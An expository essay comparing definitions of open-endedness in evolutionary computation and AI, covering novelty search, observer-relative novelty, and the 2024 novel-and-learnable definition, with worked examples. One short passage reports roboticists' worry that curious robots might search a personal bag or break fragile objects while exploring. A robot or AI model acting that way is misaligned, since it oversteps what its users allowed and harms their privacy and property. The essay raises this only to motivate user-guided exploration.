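# Observer-relative definitions of open-endedness and the objection that a target always remains

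## The objection and what would count as conceding it

A system is open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things without end. The standard example is life on Earth. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes natural evolution as a single run of a single algorithm that invented all of nature and, several billion years on, never seems to end. By contrast, a typical evolutionary program solves its problem or gets stuck after a couple of days. One line of research has tried to close this gap by removing the program's goal. Critics object that the goal is still there and the designer has only moved it into the way the program measures novelty, the judge who decides what is interesting, or the design of the world that the program explores.

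Definitions of open-endedness published in 2023 and 2024 make the observer explicit. The observer is whoever or whatever judges the artifacts a system produces, and can be a person, a group, an algorithm or the system itself. An artifact is one item in the sequence the system produces, such as a picture, a task or a proof. The 2023 definition requires a process that keeps producing what an observer finds new, and the 2024 definition requires artifacts that are both novel and learnable to an observer. If the observer's standards decide what counts, it is fair to ask whether the system still has a goal, now set by those standards.

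### Searching without an objective

An objective function scores every candidate solution by how close it comes to what the designer wants, and the search favours high scores. In evolutionary computation, a program keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. In this field the objective function is called the fitness function. If the designer wants a robot that can get through a maze, the obvious fitness function rewards robots for ending up near the exit.

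The route to a goal often starts by leading away from it. To free your fingers from a Chinese finger trap, you have to push them together first, since pulling them apart achieves nothing. The same problem arises in a maze with a dead end right beside the exit. If robots are scored by how close they get to the exit, those in the dead end score well, their offspring end up there too, and the search stalls. Researchers call such a fitness function deceptive.

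Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, threw the fitness function out and rewarded candidates for doing something that earlier candidates had not done. Their algorithm, novelty search, works like this:

1. The experimenter picks a behaviour description, a few numbers that sum up what a candidate did. In the maze these are the coordinates of the spot where the robot stands when its time runs out. The route it took does not count.
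2. The program keeps an archive of past behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared.
3. For each new candidate, the program finds the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population, and takes the average distance to them as the novelty score:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

4. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce. Any candidate whose score passes a threshold also enters the archive, and the cycle starts again.

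Here μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour, and dist is a measure of difference that the experimenter supplies. A high score means that few earlier candidates ended up nearby. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit, but uses the result only as a stopping condition.

In the harder of two mazes, a robot had to pass through regions of much lower fitness to reach the exit. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. The same evolutionary algorithm with the same settings, rewarded for closeness to the exit, solved it in 3, and random selection solved it in 4. Novelty search and fitness-based search both solved the easier maze in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for fitness-based search. Random selection solved the easier maze in only 21 of 40 runs, so novelty search is not just random wandering. Lehman and Stanley also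 evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Robots with controllers selected for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for those selected for distance.

Novelty search's advantage over fitness-based search has limits. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), the same two researchers ran a different evolutionary method on 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than fitness-based search did, but every method did worse as the mazes got harder, and few mazes with a shortest path above 80 squares were reliably solved by any method.

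### Who chose the description?

Lehman and Stanley describe a robot by where it ends up because, they say, what matters in a maze is reaching the goal, not how the robot gets there. They also write that a novelty measure, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain". Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, point out that if the description were the robot's final orientation, a robot spinning on the spot could produce every possible behaviour without exploring anything. By choosing final location instead, Lehman and Stanley built into the search their knowledge that the task was to reach a place. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, write that the experimenter has to know which features of behaviour affect fitness, though not how they affect it.

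Lehman and Stanley's follow-up runs on the hard maze give some idea of how much the choice of behaviour description matters. Recording the robot's position 200 times, for a description of 400 numbers, did no significant harm. Dividing the maze into a four-by-four grid, which left only sixteen distinct behaviours, made the search about three times slower. Describing each robot by its fitness score alone cut the successes to 11 of 40. Many descriptions work, but the ones that work well all record where the robot is.

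Novelty search's success also depended partly on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could be novel by drifting into the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-based search solved it in 2 of 100, which is not significantly different.

Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) draw the harshest conclusion in *Agent Spaces*. They argue that because a person supplies the behaviour description, the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all depend on that person's beliefs, and nobody can cleanly separate the algorithm from the problem or from the people applying it. They then look for a description that fits any problem. One candidate compares how two agents act in the same situations, but somebody has to choose and weight those situations. Their own proposal averages over the situations an agent actually meets,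 which removes the hand-picked set but still requires a measure of the difference between two actions and a rule for how much later steps count.

*BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) estimates novelty without an archive, nearest neighbours or an assumed distance between behaviours, but it still needs a space of behaviours. *Desperately Searching for Something* (Bowman and Grindrod, 2022), which is favourable to novelty search, calls the quest for novelty itself a "meta objective" and argues that we have to ask how we decided which space to search, and why.

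### The reply that novelty looks backward

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley anticipate the complaint that novelty is just another objective. They answer that "objective" has a settled use in their field, as a description of where the search should go. Novelty favours no particular region, and it changes with every new discovery because it depends on where the search has already been. They argue that calling both objectives loses a distinction that scientific language ought to help us draw.

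This reply has some merit. The first robot to reach an empty corner scores well, and the tenth to stop there scores badly, although the corner has not moved. No ordinary fitness function behaves like that. But the usage is less settled than the reply suggests. Lehman and Stanley themselves describe hard maze runs in which finding novel behaviour "is the objective", and *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) calls exploration and novelty its "sole objective". Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, contrast novelty with a "static" objective, which allows for novelty to be an objective that changes.

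Wiegand (2021), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, gives another argument against the reply. He argues that novelty search does have aims if we consider the archive as a whole instead of single candidates. It aims to spread the archive over the space so that no point is far from it, and to keep the archive's own members well apart. He ran a simplified version in an unbounded five-dimensional space, 50 times for each of several population sizes. In every version with a separate breeding population, the archive stopped expanding into new regions within 500 generations and continued to fill in regions it already covered. The result may not carry over to robots in mazes, because he simplified considerably by measuring distance between genomes, not behaviours. His description of what the rule rewards still applies there, since it follows from the scoring formula and the threshold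 for entering the archive.

### Three things a target can be

Wiegand and Lehman and Stanley can both be right, because "target" covers more than one thing.

"Target" can mean an end state, which is a particular outcome that is named before the search starts and at which the search could stop. The exit of a maze is an example.

"Target" can mean a fixed scoring rule, which rates each artifact, possibly in the light of earlier ones, without specifying an outcome at which to stop. The novelty formula is an example. Its scores change constantly, but the formula, the description and the distance measure stay as the experimenter set them.

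"Target" can also mean a standard used only to judge a system from outside. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics", a set of measurements of how open-ended an artificial world is. Stanley and colleagues recount that a simulated world called Geb passed the test at its highest level, although it plainly fell far short of nature. Bedau's test did not affect which of Geb's creatures reproduced.

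The same kind of formula can be used to select what a search tries next or to describe how it explored. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) scores each proposed experiment by its distance from the nearest one already tried, which is very close to novelty search with k set to one. The paper uses this score only to describe the search, not to select the next proposal.

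A scoring rule can be fixed and still have no end state. Suppose a program works on an endless sheet of squared paper with one square marked. An unmarked square scores 1 and a marked square scores 0. At each step, the program marks a square that scores 1 and touches the marked region. Because the sheet is endless, there is always another such square to mark. No particular square is the program's target, and marking one never completes the process.

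If the same program runs on a chessboard, every square scores 0 after 63 steps. The rule and the edges of the board together make the program fill the board, although nobody wrote that goal into it. Real novelty search has a milder version of this problem. Doncieux and colleagues note that it tends to cover a bounded space evenly. An end state can therefore come from the domain even if nobody specified it.

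The endless sheet also shows how easy it is to have no end state, since the program never finishes but never does anything worth watching. Lehman and Stanley concede something similar about their maze, where the search could go on forever breeding robots that stop in very slightly different places, a result they call "underwhelming" to a human observer. Open-endedness was supposed to mean new and interesting things, and a definition that includes "interesting" requires an observer who finds them so.

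### Four questions for each case

1. Is there an end state, either named in advance or implied by the limits of the domain?
2. Is there a fixed scoring rule?
3. Does it steer the system?
4. Who set it?

A judge steers a system if the system would have produced something different without it. A judge that steers is called a proxy observer. It sits inside the system, and its judgements shape what comes next. An external observer watches without influencing the output. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI agent proposes training methods, and a second model rejects any proposal it does not rate as surprising enough. This filter steers even though it leaves the agent's objective unchanged, because the winning methods were markedly more novel with it than without it.

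Defenders who admit that an end state steers the search concede the objection, because the system is then an ordinary goal-directed search that takes an indirect route. If they admit instead that the search is steered by a fixed scoring rule the designer set, they concede Raisbeck and colleagues' charge that a person's prior choice decides what survives. They do not thereby concede that the search is heading toward any particular end state, and a critic who claims that it is needs a further argument, perhaps from the limits of the domain.

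Judging a system by a fixed, human standard concedes nothing about the system, as long as the standard never influences what the system does. The verdict "open-ended" may then depend on who is judging, which is a real problem for a definition but a different objection from the one about hidden goals.

The existence of a rule cannot be enough reason to concede the objection either. Natural evolution has survival and reproduction, and if any regularity in what persists counts as a target, then evolution has a target too and the objection no longer identifies anything particular to machines. So it matters who set the rule. A designer may have written it by hand or set it less directly. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each frame of a simulation by how little it resembles any earlier frame, and uses a pretrained model to measure resemblance. The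 experimenters chose the model but did not write down what it treats as similar. If the system's own products changed the rule in ways that nobody had laid down, a critic could no longer claim that the target is fixed, but could still ask who decided how the rule may change.

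## The 2023 definition: a process that keeps producing what an observer finds new

Whether something is new depends on what you compare it with. Artificial life, the field that tries to recreate features of living systems in software and other media, already had a definition built on this idea in 2016. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) start from two possible meanings of "open-ended", that a process never stops or that it has no specific objective. A process can have one property without the other. For example, a pattern that repeats forever never stops but has already settled into its final behavior, while a roll of the dice has no objective but ends within a second. Banzhaf and colleagues want a process to have both properties and to keep producing novelty. To define novelty, they need a model of the system.

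### Novelty relative to a model

A model, in their sense, describes the kinds of thing a system contains and how those things behave. A meta-model supplies the concepts for writing such descriptions, much as the key of a map explains its symbols. Banzhaf and colleagues then sort changes into three types:

- **Variation** is a change that the model already allows for. A finch's beak gets longer, or a variable goes from 4 to 5.
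- **Innovation** forces a change to the model, but the existing concepts are enough to describe it. A new species joins an ecosystem.
- **Emergence** requires a new concept. A model that contains only single cells needs one when cells join up into a multicellular organism.

Under this definition, a system is open-ended if it can keep producing innovation or emergence. Variation does not count, because every system that changes produces it. For example, a car's speed and fuel level vary without giving the car a new kind of part.

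In Banzhaf and colleagues' example, the model belongs to someone watching the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The viewer's model contains only cells at first. Soon some groups of cells cycle through the same shapes, and the viewer needs the idea of an object made of cells to describe them, which is emergence. Then the viewer notices objects that travel across the grid, called gliders, and adds a new type of object to the model, which is innovation. Eventually the viewer finds that these objects can combine into a working general-purpose computer, which is emergence again. Only the viewer's description has changed, while the grid's rule has stayed the same.

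A viewer who already knows about gliders therefore sees no innovation when the first one appears. Banzhaf and colleagues accept this, and point out that if a biologist's model already includes a species, its arrival does not take the system outside the model.

Definitions also differ in which model they compare new things with. Banzhaf and colleagues use the current model, so the first multicellular organism is emergence and a later one of another kind is only innovation. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, would use the model the observer had at the start, so later transitions of the same kind still count in full. He also counts endless variation as a kind of open-endedness, since a fixed space of possibilities can be too large for evolution to explore within the lifetime of the universe. The same history can therefore count as open-ended under Taylor's definition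 but not under the one Banzhaf and colleagues use.

The model can be part of the program instead of existing only in a viewer's head. Take a simulation of birds that sometimes form flocks. A viewer can spot a flock on the screen, or the programmer can add a detector that reports one, and neither changes how the birds fly. But if the programmer has the program turn each detected flock into a new component of the simulation, the judgement that a flock has formed affects what happens next. Banzhaf and colleagues would like programs to write such code themselves, without the programmer having anticipated flocks. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) keep the scheme but rename emergence "transformation". They explain that one obstacle to programs writing their own code is that most programming languages are designed to prevent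 a program from changing its code as it runs.

### The definition and its proof

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, keep the observer in their definition but drop the model. They count more than 200 machine learning papers that used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, and complain that very few tried to define it. Earlier definitions had combined many properties, such as autonomy and intrinsic motivation (roughly, curiosity), whereas Sigaud and colleagues look for a single elementary property.

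The 2023 definition applies to a process, meaning anything that generates artifacts over time. The artifacts can be of any kind, and they can repeat. The process is open-ended for a given observer if, whatever moment you pick, it will later produce an artifact that this observer finds new. The new artifacts may be rare, with a million repeats between one and the next. The observer can be a person who cannot explain their judgements, or an algorithm with a built-in measure of novelty.

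Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct artifacts. To prove this, let |Tok_t| be the number of distinct artifacts it has produced up to time t. By the definition, something new appears at some later time t′, so

$$|\mathrm{Tok}_{t'}| \ge |\mathrm{Tok}_t| + 1.$$

We can apply the definition again starting from t′, and repeat this indefinitely. After N rounds, the count has gone up by at least N. Since N can be as large as we like, the count has no upper bound.

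The proof excludes every finite domain. Neither a program that fills a chessboard nor one that evolves strings of 100 ones and zeros can be open-ended, although there are about 10³⁰ such strings. Banzhaf and colleagues suspect that no finite discrete system can be open-ended in the strict sense, and call a system "effectively" open-ended if it still has room for more innovation or emergence. Sigaud and colleagues also admit that real agents have finite lives, so a finite set of goals may look open-ended in practice. Since nobody can watch an agent for ever, they suggest plotting the number of new goals against time. They count the agent as open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even logarithmically, but not if it levels off towards a constant. Somebody still has to mark each goal as new or old, and researchers disagree over whether open-endedness can be measured at all.

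The proof also assumes, without stating it, that the observer never calls a repeat new. A forgetful observer could keep finding new pictures in a process that only alternates between two. Sigaud and colleagues have in mind observers who compare each artifact with all the earlier ones, which deals with this case, but the definition refers only to the observer's perspective. The converse doesn't hold either, because a process can produce infinitely many distinct artifacts without seeming to produce anything new to an observer who thinks they are all the same.

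### Counting for ever

Sigaud and colleagues apply the definition to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward that depends on the goal it is currently pursuing. They treat the goals as the artifacts, so the learning problem is open-ended if an open-ended process generates the goals.

The 2023 paper gives two cases that qualify too easily as open-ended. In the first, an agent has to count from 1 to N, and N keeps growing. In the second, a physical agent has to travel at a given speed, and each target is higher than the last, but the targets converge on the agent's top speed. If the top speed is 10 metres per second and each new target halves the remaining gap, the targets are 5, 7.5, 8.75, 9.375 and so on. No target repeats, so a naive observer finds something new every time.

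The speed case matters more for the objection about hidden goals. Its targets approach a single value, 10 metres per second, yet the process meets the definition. Meeting the definition is therefore no evidence that a process has no target.

The first repair is to make the observer more demanding, so that artifacts must be "substantially" or "interestingly" new. This excludes the sequence of target speeds. Suppose a new target must differ by at least 0.1 metres per second from every earlier one. The sixth target, about 9.84, passes, but the seventh is less than 0.08 above it and fails, as does every later target. The observer has to choose the threshold, but any threshold above zero would end the sequence, because only finitely many speeds between 0 and 10 can be separated by a fixed gap.

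Counting is harder to exclude. An observer who demands a gap of two can reject the goals 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the goals 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on eventually meet any fixed minimum gap and keep meeting it. To reject them, the observer has to decide that bigger numbers are more of the same. This is reasonable, and Banzhaf and colleagues build it in when they class the step from 4 to 5 as variation. But it is a judgement about what is interesting, and the 2023 definition includes no guidance on how to make it.

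The second repair requires new goal spaces as well as new goals. In a "first-order" problem, all goals come from one goal space, such as the space of speeds. In a "second-order" problem, one open-ended process generates an endless sequence of goal spaces, and another generates goals within each. A robot might start with goals for speed, move on to goals for the position of a cup, and later to goals for arranging several objects on a table. Both trivial cases fail this requirement because each stays in a single goal space.

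Sigaud and colleagues concede that a second-order problem can still generate a trivial variety of goal spaces. For example, the first space could contain the arrangements of one cup, the second those of two cups, and the third those of three. This is counting again, now at the level of goal spaces, and a third-order definition would have the same problem. The observer also has more to decide, because they must now judge whether a goal space is new as well as whether a goal is.

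Banzhaf and colleagues' scheme has the same weakness. One of their examples of innovation is adding a coordinate, so that a system described by x and y now needs x, y and z. A program that added a coordinate every hour would innovate forever. If the modeller had written "any number of coordinates" at the start, the same program would produce only variation. Other definitions have this problem too. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor discusses a simple evolving program that Hintze presented in 2019. Hintze claimed that it met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution.

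The 2023 definition also does not require the agent to get better at anything, which Sigaud and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. The 2024 definition adds a learnability requirement, but it applies to the observer, who must find a given artifact easier to predict after seeing more of the earlier ones.

### Where the goals come from

A process that generates goals is full of targets, so it is fair to ask whose they are. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish three origins.

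Goals can come from the environment, in which case whoever built the environment chose them. For example, the designers of Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, specified a finite list of tasks that raised a program's evolutionary fitness. Banzhaf and colleagues report that evolution stagnated once the programs had solved these tasks, because nothing inside the system could produce new ones.

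Alternatively, the agent can generate its own goals, which makes it "autotelic" in the terminology of Sigaud and colleagues. The most efficient way is to pick goals at the edge of what the agent has already achieved, so that the edge keeps moving outwards. This does not guarantee open-endedness, since an autotelic agent may keep drawing from the same limited set of goals. It also does not remove the designer's influence. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the 2023 definition, describes a need built into a robot, such as keeping its battery charged or collecting images of fruit, as a purpose of the designer. Even when the robot learns what a user wants, some criterion from the designer guides the learning.

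A designer can supply such a criterion without foreseeing any of the goals it produces. *DREAM Architecture* (2020) defines an open-ended learner as one that can learn a task when its designer knew neither the task nor the domain in advance. The goals of such a learner are unforeseen, but the designer still chose the rule that produces them.

Finally, people or other agents can influence an agent's goal generator through demonstrations, instructions or feedback. Sigaud and colleagues call such an agent "teachable". Roboticists want this for practical reasons. Baldassarre and colleagues complain that open-ended robots "get hooked" on anything interesting, and worry that one might search a personal bag or break something fragile. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025), the user tells the robot a purpose, a large language model works out which objects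 are relevant, and the robot favours them as it explores. The robot still chooses what to learn within those bounds. The engineers have deliberately restored a target, but it is a class of tasks with no single outcome at which to stop.

### The four questions

The definition does not specify an end state, and the proof excludes domains small enough to be exhausted. The process can still approach a limit forever, as the robot's speeds do. Each goal is an end state for the agent while it pursues that goal, but the sequence continues after the agent reaches it.

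Whether there is a fixed scoring rule depends on the observer. An algorithm with a novelty formula has a fixed rule, while a person may change their mind about what counts as new. Banzhaf and colleagues' modeller revises the standard whenever the system outgrows it, while Taylor's modeller keeps the original standard.

The observer's standard does not affect which targets the robot produces, so replacing a naive observer with a demanding one changes only the verdict. The goal generator determines those targets, and the definition puts no condition on how it works. Engineers can still build a proxy for the observer into the system. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) write in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* that researchers in computational creativity evaluate most systems by an external observer's goals and often build those goals into the system.

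The observer sets the standard of novelty, and the 2023 definition lets anyone be the observer. The designer, sometimes with input from the user, sets the rule that generates the goals. A critic who locates the target in the goal generator therefore has a stronger case than one who locates it in the observer's standard, and the system's defenders cannot answer the stronger objection by showing that the system meets the definition.

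## The 2024 definition: artifacts both novel and learnable to an observer

The 2023 definition leaves the meaning of "new" to the observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, by Hughes, Dennis and six colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), defines an artifact as new to observers if they could not have predicted it from what they had seen so far. We can therefore calculate novelty by measuring prediction error. The paper uses the definition in an argument about superhuman AI, but the definition applies to anything that produces artifacts one after another.

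### Novel and learnable

A system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first t artifacts, an observer can use a statistical model to predict any later artifact X_T. Hughes and colleagues write ℓ(t, T) for the loss, which is larger when the prediction is worse. They average the loss over the randomness in the system, roughly as if the observer had watched many identical copies of it. Below, L(t, T) stands for that average.

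The sequence is **novel** if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ L(t,T') > L(t,T).$$

If the observer stops learning at any time t, then for every later artifact there is an even later one that is harder for it to predict.

The sequence is **learnable** if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ L(t',T) < L(t,T).$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. An artifact is learnable if the observer predicts that same artifact better the more it has seen beforehand.

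Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research lab whose artifacts are its papers and whose observer is a student at another lab. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still, so the papers are novel. They are learnable if reading the earlier ones helps the student predict the later ones.

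Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Suppose a system keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse might find every design novel but learn nothing from them. An alien engineer with vast knowledge could understand every design but be surprised by none. Only someone in between, such as a student of aerospace engineering, would find the designs both novel and learnable.

Learnability requires every artifact to help the observer predict every later one, so the lab's twelfth paper must make its five-hundredth at least slightly easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues call this condition "rather strict".

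### The noisy television

An artifact can be hard to predict without being interesting. Early curious programs earned reward for their own prediction errors. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to work from 1991. These programs got stuck on anything random, because random events never stop producing errors. The first remedy was to reward only errors that shrink over time.

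The standard thought experiment is a television that shows random pictures. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put one in a simulated nine-room maze in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. The agent earned a reward for reaching the last room and additional rewards for events it predicted badly. It could change the television's channel at random. The agent learned to reach the last room far more slowly with the television than without it, although it eventually succeeded in some long runs.

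The problem persists in recent tests. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), agents explored a grid in which half the cells behaved predictably and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent that followed the original curiosity method had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. The early remedy reduced the error to 2.94, which was still no better than moving at random.

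Hughes and colleagues test their definition on two such televisions. One shows uniform noise. It is learnable at first, because the observer gradually learns that all pictures are equally likely. Once the observer's model has settled, the only uncertainty left is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the system and no better model could remove it. This uncertainty is on average the same for every frame, so later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, and the television is not novel.

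The formula in fact excludes this television from the start, because an observer that stops learning after ten frames predicts frame 11 and frame 11,000 equally badly, on average.

In the other example, someone keeps switching the television to a random channel, and each channel has its own kind of noise. Each switch may bring something new, but watching the old channels does not help an observer predict the next one. If every channel lasts ten frames, for example, watching frames 12 to 18 does not help predict frame 35, which belongs to a channel that has not started yet. So this television is not learnable. If chance picks every channel in the same way, it is also not novel by the formula, because all the channels still to come are equally hard to predict.

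### Where "interesting" went

Hughes and colleagues account for interestingness through the observer's choice of loss function rather than through a separate term in either formula. They count a feature of an artifact as interesting if the observer decides it is useful to learn about. The student in their example studies a paper's method closely and ignores its font, so the student's loss function gives no weight to fonts.

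Elsewhere, the paper equates interestingness with learnability, but the two are different. The loss function determines which features count, while learnability is whether those features get easier to predict. A lottery player cares a great deal about the winning numbers but cannot learn to predict them.

We can see how much each condition helps to exclude dull systems by applying the formulas to a system that is as dull as possible. The two calculations below are not in Hughes and colleagues' paper, but they use its formulas unchanged.

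### A random walk

A walker starts at 0 and tosses a fair coin before every step, moving one step up on heads and one step down on tails. Each artifact is a record of the walker's new position and the step that led there. Two observers watch the same walk. One scores only predictions of the position and the other only predictions of the step, both by squared error.

The position observer can do no better than predict that the walker will be where it is now, because up and down are equally likely. Each toss still to come adds 1 to the expected squared error, so

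$$L(t,T) = T - t.$$

The step observer's best prediction is 0, halfway between a step up and a step down, so its squared error is always 1.

| Last artifact seen (t) | Artifact to predict (T) | Expected error, position | Expected error, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 20 | 5 | 1 |

The walk meets both conditions, novelty and learnability, for the position observer. After seeing only the first 10 artifacts, this observer finds each later position harder to predict than the one before. Seeing five more artifacts halves its error on artifact 20. The walk fails both conditions for the step observer, because later steps are no harder to predict than earlier ones and seeing more artifacts doesn't make them easier to predict.

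Coin tosses determine each of the walker's steps, so it has no target, but it still meets the definition for one of its observers. A system can therefore be open-ended in this sense without having a target, and naming an observer does not give it one. A critic who thinks the observer's standard is the system's hidden goal would have to say that the same coin tosses have one goal for the first observer and another for the second.

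This result is awkward for the definition, because almost nobody would call a random walk open-ended in the way that evolution is. Both observers see the same records and predict as well as anyone could, so they reach opposite verdicts only because their loss functions differ. Requiring artifacts to be novel and learnable does not exclude the random walk unless the loss function is suitably chosen.

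### Two symbols are enough

The walk can visit infinitely many positions, but an even simpler system prints only 0s and 1s, in an endless row. Each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. The observer knows this rule and gives a probability for each later symbol. The loss is the usual one for such forecasts, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the symbol that appeared. Its average measures the observer's uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

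If the latest symbol is 1, the next is a 0 with probability 0.1. The symbol after that is a 0 if exactly one of the two transitions is a switch, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. In general, the probability that the symbol k places ahead differs from the latest one is

$$p_k = \frac{1-0.8^k}{2}.$$

The observer's uncertainty is about 0.47 bits for the next symbol, 0.68 for the second, 0.80 for the third and 0.99 for the tenth. It keeps rising towards 1 bit without reaching it, so later symbols are always harder to predict and the row is novel. The row is also learnable, because each symbol the observer sees brings later ones a place closer and makes them easier to predict.

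So a system with only two artifacts can meet the 2024 definition forever. It cannot meet the 2023 definition by Sigaud and colleagues, which they proved requires infinitely many distinct artifacts. The 2024 definition is not simply stricter than the 2023 one, although Hughes and colleagues present it as a more precise version. A source of random decimals of unlimited length can meet the 2023 definition for a naive observer and fail the 2024 one, while the row of 0s and 1s meets only the 2024 one.

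Whether the row counts as open-ended again depends on the loss function. An observer who cares only whether each symbol is a switch always has the same 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the row fails both conditions. We could also exclude the row by requiring that the loss eventually exceed any limit, since the row's loss never exceeds 1 bit. But the random walk would still qualify, because its loss has no limit.

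### Can a fixed distribution stay novel?

These results conflict with an informal argument by Hughes and colleagues. They say that the foundation models of their time, large models trained on a fixed dataset, were not open-ended for any observer who could model that data. They argue that a learnable data distribution cannot stay novel forever, because the observer eventually removes all the uncertainty that comes from ignorance.

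The row of 0s and 1s is a counterexample to this claim as it stands. The rule never changes and the observer knows it from the beginning, so there is no ignorance to remove. If a fair coin toss decides the first symbol, every later symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. The distribution therefore stays fixed from one symbol to the next, but the row remains novel.

The argument also requires the artifacts to be independent of one another, as the frames of the first television are. When each artifact depends on the one before, chance accumulates, and artifacts further ahead are harder to predict even for someone who knows everything about the system. The argument therefore works for a model that repeatedly answers the same prompt from scratch, but not necessarily for one that builds on its own earlier output. Hughes and colleagues allow for this when they note that a foundation model's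 output depends on its context, which in their words "breaks the logic" of the argument.

The difficulty arises because learnability covers two kinds of improvement. Observers can predict better because they have found a better rule, or merely because their information is more recent. The observers of the walk and the row improve only in the second way.

Schmidhuber's older *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) treats data as interesting to an observer only while the observer is still finding better ways to compress it. It measures progress by the number of bits that a better method saves on the history already stored. Schmidhuber calls a dark room boring because the observer soon predicts everything in it, and a screen of white noise boring because the observer never gets better at predicting it. By the same test, a random walk is boring to anyone who already knows how it works.

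Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the loss, which would have a similar effect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* does this for curious agents. Hughes and colleagues offer it only as a practical aid for cases where an observer can merely estimate the averages in the formulas, but it would change the result for both dull systems. For an observer frozen after artifact 10 of the walk, the whole expected error of 10 on artifact 20 comes from coin tosses that have not happened yet. Subtracting it leaves 0, as it does for every other pair of artifacts, so the walk fails both conditions. The row of symbols also fails both.

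### What the loss may depend on

An observer free to choose any loss function could make any system qualify as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues address this in a footnote by requiring that the loss treat artifacts and predictions equally, and that the observer fix it in advance, without any knowledge of the system.

They explain that without this constraint, an observer could discard the system's artifacts, make up others and score those instead. For example, someone watching a blank screen could ignore it, toss coins and score predictions of the resulting random walk. The errors would match those in the table's position column, so the blank screen would count as open-ended. In the research lab example, this would be like the student judging a stack of papers by an invented line of research instead of reading them.

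*ROTATE* (2025) shows how hard the constraint can be to respect in practice. It describes a program that trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. In each round the program trains a new teammate, largely to maximise the agent's "cooperative regret", the gap between how well the teammate does with its ideal partner and with the agent. To argue that the program is open-ended under the 2024 definition, the paper treats the agent as the observer, the teammates as the artifacts and the regret as the loss. Novelty then holds "by construction", because the program trains each teammate to make the loss high.

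This choice breaks the footnote's rule, since the loss is the very quantity that the system maximises. The argument also has a gap. The formula freezes the agent at one round and requires ever harder teammates for that frozen agent, whereas the program trains each new teammate against the latest agent. If the program ever found the teammate with the highest possible regret for the current agent, no later teammate could be harder for that agent once frozen, and novelty would fail. (The program also rewards teammates for competence, so it does not maximise regret alone.)

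The footnote restricts the loss but not the observer's model. Hughes and colleagues suggest a learning algorithm as the natural choice of model, but the formulas don't require it to learn well. Suppose you are convinced that a parked car is about to drive off at one kilometre a minute. At every moment you predict that it will be ten kilometres away in ten minutes, and it never moves. Your error grows the further ahead you predict, so the car is novel to you. Your predictions for any given time, such as noon, become less wrong as that time approaches, so the car is also learnable. It meets both conditions only because you never learn from your mistakes.

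### Time limits, codes and odds

Hughes and colleagues offer three variations on the definition.

A system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to a time horizon τ, when observation stops, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them however large τ is. The paper's example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. The novelty of its abilities started to level off after about a month of training, so the paper gives it a horizon of about one month. The novelty condition has to be loosened somewhat for a finite horizon, because in any finite set of artifacts one must be the hardest to predict, or tie for hardest, and nothing harder can follow it before time runs out.

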